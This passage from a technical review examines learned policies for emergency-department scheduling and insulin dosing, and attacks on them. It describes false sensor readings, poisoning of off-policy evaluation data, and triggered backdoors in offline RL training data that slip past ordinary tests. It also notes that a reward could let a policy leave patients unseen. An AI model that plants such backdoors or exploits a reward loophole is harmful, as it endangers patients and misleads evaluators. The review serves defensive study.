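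Each minute of waiting counted as 30 for a level 1 patient, 15 for level 2 and 1 for levels 3 to 5. In the four-patient example, either of the higher weights would put the urgent patient first. But level 3 patients, who made up 40 per cent of arrivals, had the same weight as level 5 patients.

Lee and Lee compared the policy with six rules at four arrival rates, simulating 50 two-week periods at each rate. One of their measures was the share of level 1 and 2 patients who stayed longer than the average treatment time plus 60 minutes for level 1 or 180 minutes for level 2.

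| Who goes next | 7 arrivals an hour | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earliest arrival | 38.6% | 95.5% | 99.9% | 100% |
| Shortest remaining treatment | 24.3% | 40.4% | 38.0% | 31.4% |
| Furthest behind schedule | 38.6% | 95.5% | 99.9% | 100% |
| Urgency combined with remaining treatment | 11.1% | 18.2% | 19.9% | 30.4% |
| Urgency combined with waiting time | 1.0% | 4.0% | 32.5% | 61.8% |
| Most urgent, then earliest arrival | 7.2% | 19.9% | 21.1% | 13.9% |
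| Learned policy | 0.9% | 1.4% | 1.6% | 1.6% |

At the hospital's normal rate of seven arrivals an hour, a simple rule combining urgency and waiting time did almost as well as the learned policy. The learned policy's advantage was larger when the department was busier.

The learned policy did less well on weighted waiting time, which was the stated objective. Strict urgency beat it at nine and ten arrivals an hour, and shortest-first also beat it at ten. Lee and Lee still prefer the learned policy, because strict urgency discharged almost no level 5 patients and both rules left level 1 and 2 patients waiting much longer. Their preference is sensible, but it shows that the weighted average did not capture everything they wanted from a schedule.

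The size of the gap is also odd. Patients at levels 1 and 2 waited about seven times as long under strict urgency as under the learned policy, although always taking the most urgent patient first should keep their waits short. Lee and Lee do not explain this.

The two busiest scenarios are also hard to interpret because patients arrive faster than the doctors can see them. Every patient needs a doctor for triage (7 minutes on average) and evaluation (14 minutes). Nine arrivals an hour require 189 minutes of doctors' time, but the three doctors have only 180 minutes between them. The queue grows for the whole fortnight under any policy, so the schedule mainly determines which patients are never seen.

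The reward could encourage a policy to leave patients waiting indefinitely in such a queue. When the policy picks a patient, it receives a penalty equal to that patient's weighted wait so far, but as the formula is written, it receives no penalty for a patient it never picks. The trained policy apparently did not exploit this, since it discharged patients at every level, but a longer training run or a different hospital might produce one that does.

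### Replaying two weeks in Bologna

A newer simulator models one hospital much more closely. Zattoni's (2026) doctoral thesis, *A Discrete Event Simulation and Deep Reinforcement Learning Framework for Queue Management*, simulates the general emergency department of Bologna's university hospital by replaying real arrivals, with the tests each patient had and the time each visit took. The policy periodically chooses one of 36 rules for ordering the queues, such as longest stay first, rather than choosing individual patients.

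Bologna's doctors do not follow triage levels rigidly, because minor cases would then wait too long. Zattoni imitates them with a score that starts higher for more urgent patients and rises with the time t spent in the queue:

$$\text{priority}=B_{\text{level}}+k_{\text{level}}\,t.$$

If a level 5 patient starts at 0 and gains one point a minute, for example, then after an hour she overtakes a newly arrived patient whose starting score is 60. This imitation of current practice is the baseline for the learned policies.

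Zattoni's first reward penalised the number of patients in the department and counted everyone equally. The trained policy favoured the least severe cases because they could leave soonest, just as shortest-first does with the four patients. Fixed weights for severity did not solve the problem. The final reward therefore adds a penalty that grows with the time a patient spends in the department, and extra penalties when the wait for a first doctor or the total stay exceeds the regional limit.

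Level 1 still has only twice the weight of level 5 (1 versus 0.5), so on weights alone the doctor in the earlier example would see the minor patients first. The extra penalties partly compensate for this. More importantly, the simulator has a fixed rule that the learned policy cannot override. It sends new level 1 patients straight to a doctor, who will interrupt another visit if necessary.

Zattoni trained policies with two algorithms, A2C and PPO, which learn by trial and error in the simulator. The table gives their results in minutes, averaged over several training runs.

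| | Imitated current practice | A2C | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean stay | 397.8 | 365.8 | 368.1 |
| Mean wait for a first doctor | 90.4 | 119.9 | 114.3 |
| Median wait for a first doctor | 65.3 | 58.5 | 50.1 |
| Mean wait, level 2 (limit 15) | 39.1 | 43.7 | 38.9 |
| Mean wait, level 3 (limit 60) | 100.5 | 109.2 | 97.9 |
| Mean wait, level 4 (limit 120) | 122.9 | 194.4 | 197.8 |
| Mean wait, level 5 (limit 240) | 110.6 | 165.2 | 139.4 |

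Both algorithms shortened the average stay by about half an hour, so there were roughly four fewer patients in the department at any time. They did so partly by prioritising patients who had already seen a doctor over those who had not. Most people saw a doctor sooner, but a minority waited much longer. The thesis calls the increase in the mean wait slight, although it was 33 per cent for A2C and 26 per cent for PPO. Level 4 patients waited over an hour longer on average, and their average wait was well beyond the regional limit.

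Zattoni considers the risk to these patients moderate because nurses reassess people in the waiting room. In the simulator, though, a patient's severity never changes, however long they wait, so it cannot be used to test that judgement. Staff also know least about the condition of patients who have not yet seen a doctor.

Zattoni's simulator also excludes patients who left before seeing a doctor, who made up 9.4 per cent of the department's patients in 2022 and 2023. Making minor cases wait longer would probably cause more of them to leave, and some of those who leave may be more seriously ill than they appeared at triage.

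The reward gives little protection against extreme waits either. Each patient's penalty accumulates at a capped rate, and under the regional six-hour limit on total stay, a patient who has not seen a doctor reaches that cap after nine hours. The reward therefore does not favor choosing a patient who has waited 15 hours over an otherwise identical one who has waited nine.

Some of the 36 rules favour patients who are likely to go home after their next visit. A neural network predicts this from inputs that include age and sex. If older patients tend to need more tests, these rules could push them back in the queue even when they are as ill as younger ones. The published results compare waits by severity but not by age or sex, so they cannot show whether this happened.

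The simulated mean stay for current practice, 397.8 minutes, is very close to the real 397.2. But Zattoni corrected the staffing by hand and tuned the priority score on the same two weeks of April 2024 used for the final test, so the match is weak evidence that the simulator would predict stays accurately in a different fortnight. No hospital has used the policy. Before one does, Zattoni recommends finding out how often doctors could reject its advice without losing the benefit.

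### Asking for a ward bed before the decision to admit

Much of the crowding in an emergency department comes from *boarding*, when patients who have finished their treatment there wait for a bed on a ward. Staff usually request a bed only once a doctor has decided to admit the patient. *Proactive Inpatient Bed Requests for Emergency Department Admissions* (Cheng, Argon and colleagues, 2026) studies a policy that decides every hour how many beds to request before those decisions. Because the policy requests a total for the department rather than a bed for a particular patient, errors in predicting who will need admission partly cancel out.

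The cost function penalises boarding and prepared beds that stand empty. It also penalises large requests, because sudden bursts of requests can slow the wards down. The team trained a deep Q-learning policy on this cost and compared it with simpler methods, including one based on the *newsvendor problem*, in which a seller must order newspapers before knowing how many will sell.

If the size of a request did not matter, the newsvendor answer would be to order enough beds to cover demand with probability

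$$\frac{c_b}{c_b+c_e},$$

where c_b is the cost of one boarding patient and c_e the cost of one empty bed. Suppose boarding is four times as costly, so the target is 80 per cent, and each of ten patients has an even chance of needing a bed soon. Five beds would be enough 62 per cent of the time and six beds 83 per cent, so the hospital should prepare six.

Cheng and colleagues tested the policies in a detailed simulator fitted to 2019 data from a large emergency department in North Carolina. Three non-learning policies show how much early requests could achieve.

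| Policy | Mean stay | Mean boarding time | Mean time a prepared bed stood empty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request after the decision to admit | 407 minutes | 248 minutes | 0 minutes |
| Request the expected number of admissions | 349 minutes | 96 minutes | 35 minutes |
| Request a bed for everyone | 342 minutes | 77 minutes | 357 minutes |

Requesting beds for the expected number of admissions reduces boarding by 152 minutes, compared with 171 minutes under the most extreme policy. That leaves reinforcement learning little room to improve the average, and the newsvendor method generally balanced shorter stays against empty beds better than deep Q-learning did. Deep Q-learning's advantage was that it achieved similar lengths of stay with steadier requests.

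The evaluation has some good safety features. The team trained the deep Q-learning policy in a simple, fast simulator and tested it in the more detailed one, so flaws found only in the training simulator could not inflate its test results. Both simulators model the same hospital, however. For the test, the team also replaced the neural network with a decision tree of 150 to 300 nodes that imitates it. Staff could inspect the tree before using it, although a tree of that size would take some time to check.

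They also simulated a six-week epidemic without retraining the policies. Arrivals at the second and third most urgent levels rose to about 37 per cent above normal, and early requests still reduced boarding and length of stay. But five days into the epidemic, the simulated hospital also expanded from 337 beds to 400, so the test does not show how the policies would perform in a hospital that could not add beds.

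Most of the simulations also assume that any bed suits any patient. When only 70 per cent of admitted patients could use an interchangeable bed, the average stay still fell by 15 to 55 minutes. Cheng and colleagues call for controlled studies in practice, and no hospital has yet used their policies.

### Why patients in a queue are not independent

All the scheduling policies above were trained in simulators. Learning from a department's records would avoid the simulator's assumptions, but it would be even harder than learning a drug policy from records. One patient's insulin dose does not change another patient's glucose, so a thousand patients provide a thousand largely separate pieces of evidence. Patients in a queue provide less independent evidence because treating one sooner can make others wait longer.

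Imagine that two identical patients arrive together and each needs 20 minutes with the only doctor. One has a priority sticker, so she goes first and waits 0 minutes, while the other waits 20. After many such pairs, comparing patients with and without stickers would suggest that a sticker shortens the wait by 20 minutes. But if everybody gets a sticker, the average wait is still 10 minutes. The comparison is wrong even if staff hand out the stickers at random, so hidden confounding is not the cause. Statisticians call this problem *interference*, because one person's treatment affects another person's outcome.

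Treating the whole department as a single patient and each shift as one episode would remove interference within the shift but leave very little data. If staff make 84 scheduling decisions in a 12-hour shift and each has a 90 per cent chance of matching the new policy, only about one shift in 7,000 would match on every decision. A hospital that recorded one shift a day would need about 19 years to collect one matching shift.

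Hu, Li and Wager (2026), in *Optimal Targeting in Dynamic Systems*, found a way to simplify the problem. They consider a fast track, a separate queue that treats patients quickly but has little room. Let x be a patient's characteristics and s the lengths of the two queues. The direct effect τ(x,s) is how much better this patient does on the fast track than in the regular queue. The best policy sends the patient to the fast track only if

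$$\tau(x,s)>c_s,\qquad c_s=-\sum_{s'}\big(P_1(s'\mid s)-P_0(s'\mid s)\big)V^*(s').$$

P₁ gives the probabilities of the next queue lengths s′ if the patient takes the fast track, and P₀ gives them if the patient doesn't. V*(s′) measures how well later patients can expect to do starting from s′. The threshold c_s is therefore the total loss to everyone who arrives later if this patient takes the fast track. If later patients would lose 12 points in total when someone takes the last place, a patient who would gain 5 points should join the regular queue, and one who would gain 40 should take the place.

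This result makes learning easier because the threshold depends only on the queues. With up to ten people in the regular queue and three in the fast track, there are 44 combinations of queue lengths. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm that also distinguished 100 kinds of patient would have 4,400 states to learn. The simplification assumes that the kind of patient who arrives next does not depend on how busy the department is, which could be false if ambulances go elsewhere when the department is full.

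The method also needs independent pieces of data, which a continuous record of the queues does not provide. Hu and colleagues cut the record each time the queues return to a chosen state, such as both being empty. In their model, the queues' future depends only on their current state, so the pieces between cuts are independent.

### The fast-track experiment

Hu and colleagues tested the method on simulated patients. On average, one patient arrived per unit of time. The fast track could treat one patient per unit of time, and the regular queue one every two units. All patients did worse the longer they waited, but for a quarter of them the harm grew with the square of the total time. The training records covered 2,000 to 10,000 arrivals. A simulated hospital had assigned each patient to either queue with equal probability, unless one was full.

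A rule that considered only the direct effect sent almost everyone to the fast track whenever it had room, so the fast track was often full when a patient who could not safely wait arrived. The rule performed poorly however much data it had, because its estimates left out how each assignment affected later patients.

The team also tried conservative Q-learning (CQL) and fitted Q-iteration, which is offline Q-learning without CQL's penalty. Fitted Q-iteration did better than CQL and improved with more data. Both performed well below the new method, which approached the best possible policy as the number of records grew. The two standard algorithms had one advantage in the comparison, because the team chose their discount factors using knowledge of the true model.

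In other respects the experiment favoured the new method. The team generated data that satisfied the method's assumptions, and the coin toss removed the hidden confounding that real triage decisions could bring. The simulation also left out anyone who arrived when both queues were full, so a policy that often filled both queues would receive no penalty for turning people away. A real emergency department cannot ignore those patients.

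### Testing a schedule in a working department

None of these policies has scheduled real patients. A student project at Stanford also applied offline reinforcement learning to an emergency room, but only in a purpose-built simulator. A 2026 study in *Management Science* describes a data-driven protocol that a hospital adopted for treating suitable patients in a chair instead of a bed. The protocol does not use reinforcement learning, so the study provides no evidence about the safety of a policy that learns its own schedule.

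A trial of a learned schedule would have to deal with interference between patients. If a hospital randomly assigned half the patients in a waiting room to the new policy, those patients could be seen sooner only because the other half waited longer. The hospital could instead randomise whole days or weeks, or several hospitals could take part and each use one policy at a time. These designs would have far fewer units to compare, so the trial would have to run for longer. A queue left over from one period could also affect the next, so researchers would need to leave a gap between periods or exclude the first hours of each from the analysis.

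Average waiting time can hide a few very bad cases, as can the average limits on sepsis policies, so it should not be the main safety measure in such a trial. A hospital should also report the longest waits at each level of urgency, the number of people who left without seeing a doctor and any patients whose condition worsened in the waiting room.

A run-time filter could enforce some protections without the policy having to learn them. It could send every level 1 patient straight to a doctor, as the fixed rule in Bologna's simulator does, and move anyone who has waited beyond a set limit to the front of the remaining queue. The filter would have to rank these rules, because in a surge there may be more patients beyond the limit than doctors to see them. Zattoni suggests running the simulator alongside the real department to detect when the policy starts to behave unexpectedly, with a backup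 policy ready to take over. The department's usual triage rules would be an obvious backup, since staff already know how to use them.

Lee and Lee recommend that clinicians and engineers constantly monitor a scheduling policy and that the policy keep learning as the department changes. Each update would produce a policy the original trial had not tested. Continued learning would also let anyone who could falsify the recorded waits influence later schedules. It would be safer to freeze the policy while it is in use and test each new version before it replaces the old one, first in the simulator and then on live data without using its schedules.

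## False glucose readings and altered evaluation data

A well-trained policy can still harm a patient if it receives false readings, and a bad policy can reach patients if somebody falsifies the data used to evaluate it. Researchers have tested both possibilities on simulated patients, without altering the policies' training data. One team sent false sensor readings to an insulin controller, and another altered the data used for off-policy evaluation.

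### False readings for a learned insulin controller

Chang, Krish and Rahmati (2024), in *Security Analysis of RL-Based Artificial Pancreas Systems*, tested RL4BG, a prominent insulin controller that uses deep reinforcement learning. They published an updated account in *On the Security of RL–Based Artificial Pancreas Systems* (2026). The tests gave RL4BG false inputs after it had finished training, so they did not involve data poisoning.

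The team modelled two classes of sensor fault, either of which could result from an accident or an attack. In denial-of-service faults, the sensor fails in the worst possible way. In subtle-manipulation faults, the readings are only slightly wrong but stay wrong for much longer.

Niu and Lam (2025) report in *Securing Automated Insulin Delivery Systems* that when the controller received the maximum sensor reading of 400 mg/dL, more than 40 per cent of cases ended in hypoglycaemic failure within a few hours. They also report that shifts of only about 1 mg/dL did disproportionate harm over a longer period.

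The first result probably reveals little about reinforcement learning in particular, because any controller that acts on a reading of 400 mg/dL will give a lot of insulin. The second is more surprising. Suppose a conventional calculator adds 1 unit of insulin for every 50 mg/dL above the target. A reading that is 1 mg/dL too high, which is much smaller than ordinary sensor error, then adds a negligible 0.02 units. For such small shifts to cause serious harm, the network's doses must change sharply with tiny changes in its inputs, and the shifts must keep pushing the dose in a harmful direction. An attacker can choose shifts that do this, whereas random errors partly cancel out.

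Niu and Lam rate the attack as demanding because it assumes that the attacker can read or estimate the controller's internal weights to choose the false glucose readings. An attacker who sent a constant false reading of 400 would seem to need only a way to replace the real readings.

Chang and colleagues call for adversarially robust training, in which a controller learns to cope with deliberately misleading inputs. Neither version's abstract reports a test of any defence. A simple check on how fast readings change might catch the crude attack, since glucose cannot jump from 120 to 400 mg/dL in five minutes, but it would miss a shift of 1 mg/dL.

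Emerson, Guy and McConville had already tested TD3+BC with false sensor readings, but those readings were too low, which leads a controller to give too little insulin. Readings that are falsely high lead to overdoses, which are more dangerous in the short term than underdoses.

### Where an insulin system is exposed

Niu and Lam reviewed 76 papers on attacks and defences for automated insulin systems. They describe many points of attack besides the sensor.

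| Part | What an attacker might change | Possible result |
|---|---|---|
| Wireless links | Readings or dose commands on their way between devices | A wrong dose, or no dose if the link is blocked |
| Glucose sensor | The readings themselves | A dose that suits the false reading |
| Controller, often a phone | Meal entries, stored records, alarms, dose limits or the algorithm | Wrong doses, possibly without a warning |
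| Pump | Delivery of insulin | Too much or too little insulin, whatever the controller ordered |

Some early devices sent their data without standard encryption. In 2012, an engineer showed at a security conference that he could deliver a fatal dose from 300 feet away. Most of the attacks that Niu and Lam list come from laboratory or theoretical work. The two real-world entries, a manufacturer's notice from 2018 and a recall from 2023, concern weaknesses that an attacker could use.

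ElNawawy, Hallajiyan and colleagues (2024) argue that learned models add a further weakness because they depend on data from several connected devices. *Learning from the Good Ones* (2025) studies a system in which a neural network forecasts glucose and an app turns the forecast into a recommended dose. The attacker tries to make the network forecast high glucose when the patient's glucose is normal or low. The patient must approve each dose, but this offers little protection if the displayed reading is also false. In *ROAST* (2026), the attacker can also read the patient's other data, so they can keep a false heart rate consistent with the recorded blood pressure.

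Accidental faults are a more familiar problem than attacks. For *Design and Validation of an Open-Source Closed-Loop Testbed for Artificial Pancreas Systems* (2022), Zhou, Kouzel and colleagues searched the FDA's databases for 2012 to 2021. They found 48 recalls of glucose monitors, covering 5.25 million products, and 44 recalls of insulin pumps, covering 2.45 million. They also found 2.73 million reports of adverse events involving these devices. The reports show that a controller needs protection from bad readings even without an attack, although they do not establish what caused each event.

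### Protections in current devices

Newer commercial systems protect their wireless links better. Control-IQ and Omnipod 5 check the identity of connected devices and encrypt their messages, according to Niu and Lam. Diabeloop's DBLG1 encrypts data and runs on a dedicated handset. Medtronic does not disclose details for its 780G. Encryption makes it harder to change a reading in transit, but it cannot correct a reading that was false when the sensor sent it.

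Pumps also have preset limits on dose and delivery rate. These stop a single very large overdose but not a series of permitted doses that add up to too much for a particular patient. The Medtronic 780G suspends insulin when glucose falls below a threshold, but the suspension relies on the same sensor, so it never starts if the false reading is 400. The low-glucose filter in Diabeloop's simulations would have the same problem. A run-time filter protects against false readings only if it has another source of information.

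User manuals make patients mainly responsible for monitoring their devices, which Niu and Lam consider unrealistic, especially during sleep. Some sensors have no display, so a patient cannot easily compare the original reading with the one the controller received.

One alternative is to predict each reading and raise an alarm if the real one is too far off. Tosun, Teixeira and colleagues, in *Detection of Bias Injection Attacks on the Glucose Sensor*, do this with a model of the patient and a statistical test. In simplified form, the test statistic is

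$$\frac{(\text{reading}-\text{prediction})^2}{\text{variance of the prediction error}}.$$

Suppose the model predicts 150 mg/dL with a standard deviation of 10. A reading of 180 gives a test statistic of 9, well above the usual 5 per cent threshold of 3.84. But a snack that the patient forgot to enter could produce the same reading, and telling attacks from meals is the main difficulty Tosun and colleagues address. If the true value is exactly as predicted, a false shift of 1 mg/dL gives a statistic of only 0.01, so the test would almost never detect the subtle manipulation.

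Detection also gets harder when the attacker changes fewer readings. Niu and Lam cite a 2021 detector by Astillo and colleagues, tested on virtual patients, that scored 99.9 per cent at attack rates of 50 to 90 per cent but only 54 per cent at rates of 10 to 30 per cent. On this measure, 100 per cent is perfect and 50 per cent is no better than guessing.

*GlucOS* (2024) instead limits the damage that a malicious dosing model could do. It keeps the insulin that a learned model can order within safe bounds and uses mathematical proofs to check the most critical software. Niu and Lam report that 21 virtual patients had an average time in range of 82 to 93 per cent, depending on the age group, and that one person used the system for six months. But GlucOS assumes that nobody has attacked the sensor or the pump, whereas Chang's team assumed a sound controller and a false sensor. A device that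 had to withstand both a malicious model and false readings would need the dose limits and an independent check on glucose.

### Altered records for HIV and cancer policies

False glucose readings harm the person wearing the device, but a false evaluation could affect every patient the policy is meant to treat, by making a harmful policy look safe or a good one look bad. In *Data Poisoning Attacks on Off-Policy Policy Evaluation Methods*, Lobo, Singh and colleagues (2024) measured how much someone could change an evaluation's result by altering a small share of the records.

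They assume an attacker who has the whole dataset and the policy under evaluation. The attacker also knows the discount factor and how the analyst estimates the behaviour policy and the Q-function. The attacker can change only a limited share of the records, and each record only by a limited amount. In all the experiments, they changed the recorded states but not the actions or rewards.

Two of the five tasks were medical, and both used simulated patients. The HIV task had six measurements, four treatments and 1,000 patients with 50 decisions each. The cancer task had four measurements, a yes-or-no choice about chemotherapy, and 500 patients with 30 decisions each.

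The team attacked five estimators. Bellman residual minimisation is related to fitted Q-evaluation, which fits a Q-function so that each state's value agrees with the reward and the value of the next state. Weighted importance sampling and the weighted doubly robust estimator appeared in earlier sections. Per-decision importance sampling weights each reward by the decisions made up to that point instead of by the whole episode. Consistent weighted per-decision importance sampling also divides by the sum of the weights at each step.

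The table gives 95 per cent confidence intervals for the change in the estimate, as a percentage of the original estimate.

| Estimator | HIV | Cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Bellman residual minimisation | 343 to 441% | 0.9 to 1.0% |
| Weighted doubly robust | 140 to 893% | 3.4 to 3.7% |
| Per-decision importance sampling | 1.4 to 2.4% | 9.0 to 10.7% |
| Consistent weighted per-decision | 0.1 to 0.2% | 0.5 to 0.6% |
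| Weighted importance sampling | 0 to 0.1% | 0.7% |

Lobo and colleagues summarise the HIV result as an error of more than 340 per cent from altering 3 to 5 per cent of the recorded states, but the caption to these results gives the altered share as 1.0, which would mean every record. In a separate HIV experiment with 5 per cent altered, Bellman residual minimisation had errors of 334 and 427 per cent, depending on how the team had generated the records. The 340 per cent figure is therefore about right for a 5 per cent attack, which would change 2,500 of the 50,000 recorded decisions.

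According to the published settings, the team pushed the HIV estimate down and the cancer estimate up. The largest change, which was in the HIV task, therefore shows how someone could get a good policy rejected. In the cancer task, where the attack made the policy look better, no estimator moved by more than 11 per cent. The HIV percentages may overstate the attack's effect, because the team normalised the rewards in that task. If this left the original estimate close to zero, even a modest change would be a large percentage.

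The changes to individual records were not necessarily small either. Summed over all measurements, the change to a record could be up to half the typical distance between two recorded states. With six independent, normally distributed measurements on the same scale, an attacker who altered only one could move it by about 3.5 standard deviations. A clinician might well notice a glucose reading or a viral count that far off.

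### Why some estimators moved more than others

Bellman residual minimisation is vulnerable because it estimates the value of each state from the estimated values of later ones. An error late in treatment therefore carries back to the start, where it can combine with others. If every step adds the same error e, then over 50 decisions with γ = 0.98 the total at the first decision is

$$e\,(1+\gamma+\dots+\gamma^{49})=e\,\frac{1-0.98^{50}}{1-0.98}\approx 32e.$$

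The total for the cancer task, with 30 decisions and γ = 0.95, is about 16e. This difference is far too small to explain why the HIV estimate moved several hundred times as far, so something else about the HIV task or its fitted model must also affect the estimate.

Importance sampling weights depend on an estimate of how likely the clinicians were to take each recorded action, and altered states distort that estimate. If the alterations lower the estimated probability of every recorded action by a tenth, a patient's weight after 50 decisions is 194 times its correct value. Ordinary per-decision importance sampling does not offset this, and in a pole-balancing task its error reached billions of per cent. The weighted versions divide by the sum of the weights, so if every patient's weight grows by the same factor, that factor cancels out. Lobo and colleagues suggest that this is why the weighted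 versions were more robust.

The doubly robust estimator loses its usual protection here because its model and weights come from the same altered records, so an attacker can damage both at once. In the HIV experiment with 5 per cent of records altered, its error rose from 118 per cent when the simulated clinicians randomly departed from the policy 5 per cent of the time to 1,489 per cent when they did so 25 per cent of the time. Real clinicians often disagree with a learned policy much more than 25 per cent of the time.

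Weighted importance sampling was not always robust. Its estimate changed by 100 per cent in the task of driving a car up a hill. That task had the longest episodes in the study, at 150 decisions each, and the fewest episodes, at 250.

Its good results also need careful reading, because the team measured how far an estimate moved from its original value, not how close it was to the truth. An estimator that always returned the same number would look perfectly robust by this measure. In the main HIV experiment, the simulated clinicians chose at random 10 per cent of the time, so only about 20 of the 1,000 patients would have received the policy's choice at all 50 decisions. If those patients had similar returns, shifting weight among them would hardly affect the average.

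Survival data behave differently. In the three-patient example at the start of this reference, changing patient A's outcome from survived to died moves the estimate from 0.90 to 0.01, and the size of the move is patient A's share of the total weight:

$$\frac{w_A}{\sum_i w_i}=\frac{3.24}{3.64}\approx 0.89.$$

In the 2026 sepsis study, one patient had a weight of 499.9 out of a total of about 500. Changing that patient's recorded outcome from survival to death would move a survival estimate from nearly 100% to nearly 0%. Alongside the effective sample size, analysts could report the largest share of the total weight held by any one patient, so readers can see how much the result depends on a single record, which could be wrong through forgery or clerical error.

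### Who could alter the records

Lobo and colleagues argue that full access is realistic in healthcare because researchers often publish their models so that others can check them. Publication makes it easier for an attacker to read the data and learn the method. To affect a decision about a real policy, though, the attacker must also change the copy of the data that the evaluators use, because altering a downloaded copy of a public database doesn't change anyone else's results.

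An outsider would therefore need to break into a hospital's or a database's systems. The team that develops a policy usually already has the records, the policy and the evaluation code, which is all the access the experiment assumes. A dishonest developer could also mislead in simpler ways, for example by choosing a favourable reward or reporting only the best of many versions. An independent evaluator who obtained the records directly from the hospital would remove some of these opportunities, including the chance to alter the data.

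An attacker may not need access to every record. In the HIV and cancer tasks, altering randomly chosen records did nearly as much damage as altering the most influential ones, as long as each change was designed to push the estimate in the same direction. Someone who controlled the data from one ward might therefore do considerable harm. Random changes to random records had little effect, so a stress test that only adds random noise would understate the risk of deliberate tampering.

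### Robust estimators and other checks

Two papers offer partial protection. *Adversarially-Robust TD Learning with Markovian Data* (2025) develops a policy evaluation method for data in which an adversary has changed a fraction of the rewards by any amount. It does not cover altered states, which were the target in Lobo's experiments. *On Corruption-Robustness in Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2025) allows an adversary to change rewards and next states but assumes, for technical simplicity, that the current state and action are correct.

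Robust methods can often reduce the influence of an implausibly large reward, but in survival data a false death looks exactly like a real one. If all patients count equally and somebody falsely records 5 per cent of them as dead, estimated survival falls by 5 percentage points, and no formula can recover the truth from those outcomes alone. With unequal weights, the fall can be much larger. Discarding the most influential patient does not help either. Without patient A, the estimate in the three-patient example is 0.04 / 0.40 = 0.10, which rests on two patients whose care hardly resembled the new policy.

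Other methods protect the learning of a policy instead of its evaluation. *ADG* (2025) tries to repair a corrupted dataset before training, and *Robust Policy Expansion for Offline-to-Online RL under Diverse Data Corruption* (2025) trains a policy on corrupted data and then improves it through further experience. The main experiments in both papers corrupt 30 per cent of the offline data, far more than Lobo's team did. But *ADG* uses standard robot and control benchmarks, where researchers can run the policy and measure its score directly. A hospital using such a method would still have to judge the policy from records that could have been altered.

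Lobo and colleagues tested two standard outlier detectors, which look for unusual records, on data with 5 per cent of the records altered to mislead the doubly robust estimator. One detector found at most 8 per cent of the altered medical records. The other found all of them in the cancer task and 47 per cent in the HIV task, but it also flagged 26 per cent of the genuine records in the cancer task and 16 per cent in the HIV task. At those rates, it would flag about 4,450 records in the cancer data, of which 750 would be altered.

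Such a list is useless for deleting bad data automatically, but an auditor could use it to decide where to look. The influence scores behind the attack could also help, since they rank records by how much each one affects the estimate. An auditor could compare the highest-ranked records with the hospital's original charts, laboratory results and pharmacy logs. This works only if the attacker has not altered those sources as well.

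## Backdoors planted in training data

The attacks on off-policy evaluation changed a policy's score. A backdoor can leave the score almost unchanged, because the policy misbehaves only when a trigger is present, such as an unusual combination of readings. An attacker can plant a backdoor by altering a small share of the training records.

### Why ordinary tests miss a backdoor

Let π_n be the policy that the genuine records would have produced and π̃ the policy trained on the altered ones. Let s be an ordinary state, s⁺ the same state with the trigger added, and a† the harmful action. The attacker wants two conditions to hold:

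$$\tilde\pi(\cdot\mid s)\approx\pi_n(\cdot\mid s)\qquad\text{and}\qquad\tilde\pi(a^\dagger\mid s^+)\approx 1.$$

A backdoor attack aims to keep the policy's behavior normal when the trigger is absent and make it harmful when the trigger is present. *Adversarial Inception Backdoor Attacks against Reinforcement Learning* (2024) measures success at each aim separately, using the average return without the trigger and the rate at which the trigger produces the attacker's chosen action. An ordinary test measures only the return without the trigger.

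Testers might encounter the trigger by chance, but probably not in a small trial. If the trigger occurs naturally in one decision in 10,000, a trial with 160 recommendations (about the most the RL-DITR trial could have had) would have a 1.6 per cent chance of including it. Testers would need about 30,000 decisions for a 95 per cent chance of seeing it, and one bad dose among 30,000 would barely change the average return.

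Held-out records may be no better as a test, because developers usually split one dataset at random into training and test data. If somebody altered 5 per cent of the dataset before the split, about 5 per cent of the test records will be altered too. If those records make the harmful dose look successful, off-policy evaluation will score the policy higher for choosing it.

### From altered rewards to hidden triggers

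The earliest attack in this line of work had no trigger. Ma, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Policy Poisoning in Batch Reinforcement Learning and Control*, assumed an attacker who could read the whole training set and knew the learning algorithm, but could change only the recorded rewards. They tested the attack on a two-state toy problem, two grid mazes and a simulated vehicle. Using 400 records of the vehicle's movements, they made the learned policy drive it to a destination of their choice. The changes to the rewards had a combined size of 0.73, less than 1 per cent of the original rewards' 112.94.

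Ma and colleagues also prove that, in a problem with a limited number of states and actions, changing the rewards is enough to teach this type of learner any policy at all, provided that every action appears at least once in every state. Their result includes a minimum for the sum of the changes:

$$\text{total change}\;\ge\;\tfrac12\,(1-\gamma)\,\Delta\,n_{\min}.$$

Here Δ is how much worse the attacker's policy is than the best one according to the genuine data, and n_min is the number of records for the rarest pair of state and action. With γ = 0.9 and Δ = 10, the minimum is 50 if every pair has at least 100 records, but only 0.5 if some pair has just one. Medical datasets contain many rare pairs, so the bound guarantees little for them. *When Can You Poison Rewards?* (2026) addresses the same question for linear Markov decision processes, which can have very many states, and shows which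 of them an attacker can poison.

A policy poisoned in this way behaves badly all the time, so a test with uncorrupted rewards would expose it. *BAFFLE* (Gong, Yang and colleagues, 2022) adds a trigger to avoid detection. The attacker can change the states, actions and rewards in an offline dataset but cannot access the training process or the environment. Anyone who publishes or maintains a dataset could have this level of access.

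They altered 10 per cent of the records for three simulated robots and a driving simulator, then trained nine offline algorithms on each dataset. These included batch-constrained Q-learning (BCQ), conservative Q-learning (CQL), implicit Q-learning (IQL) and TD3+BC, which researchers have also used for insulin dosing. Performance fell by an average of 3.4 per cent without the trigger, and by 47 to 65 per cent, depending on the task, when the trigger appeared for 20 consecutive steps. Twenty steps are only 2 per cent of a robot's run, but a robot that falls over early earns no reward for the rest of the run.

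In *CS-GBA*, Zhao, Ding and colleagues (2026) gave the attacker similar access but limited the changes to 5 per cent of the records. They attacked CQL, IQL and BCQ on three simulated robots. The table gives the average return for the walking robot trained with CQL.

| Trigger | 5% of records altered | 10% altered |
|---|---|---|
| Absent | 3,430 | 2,382 |
| Every 10 steps | 452 | 213 |
| Every 20 steps | 3,166 | 1,100 |
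| Every 50 steps | 3,176 | 1,735 |
| 5 steps in a row | 1,973 | 1,294 |

With 5 per cent of the training data altered, a trigger every 10 steps nearly destroyed the robot's performance, while one every 20 steps hardly affected it. The main result therefore depends heavily on how often the attacker can produce the trigger. Altering 10 per cent did more damage, but it also reduced the return by almost a third when the trigger was absent, which an ordinary test might reveal. This conflict between doing damage and avoiding detection gives testers some protection against the cruder attacks.

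### Attacks through simulators and training partners

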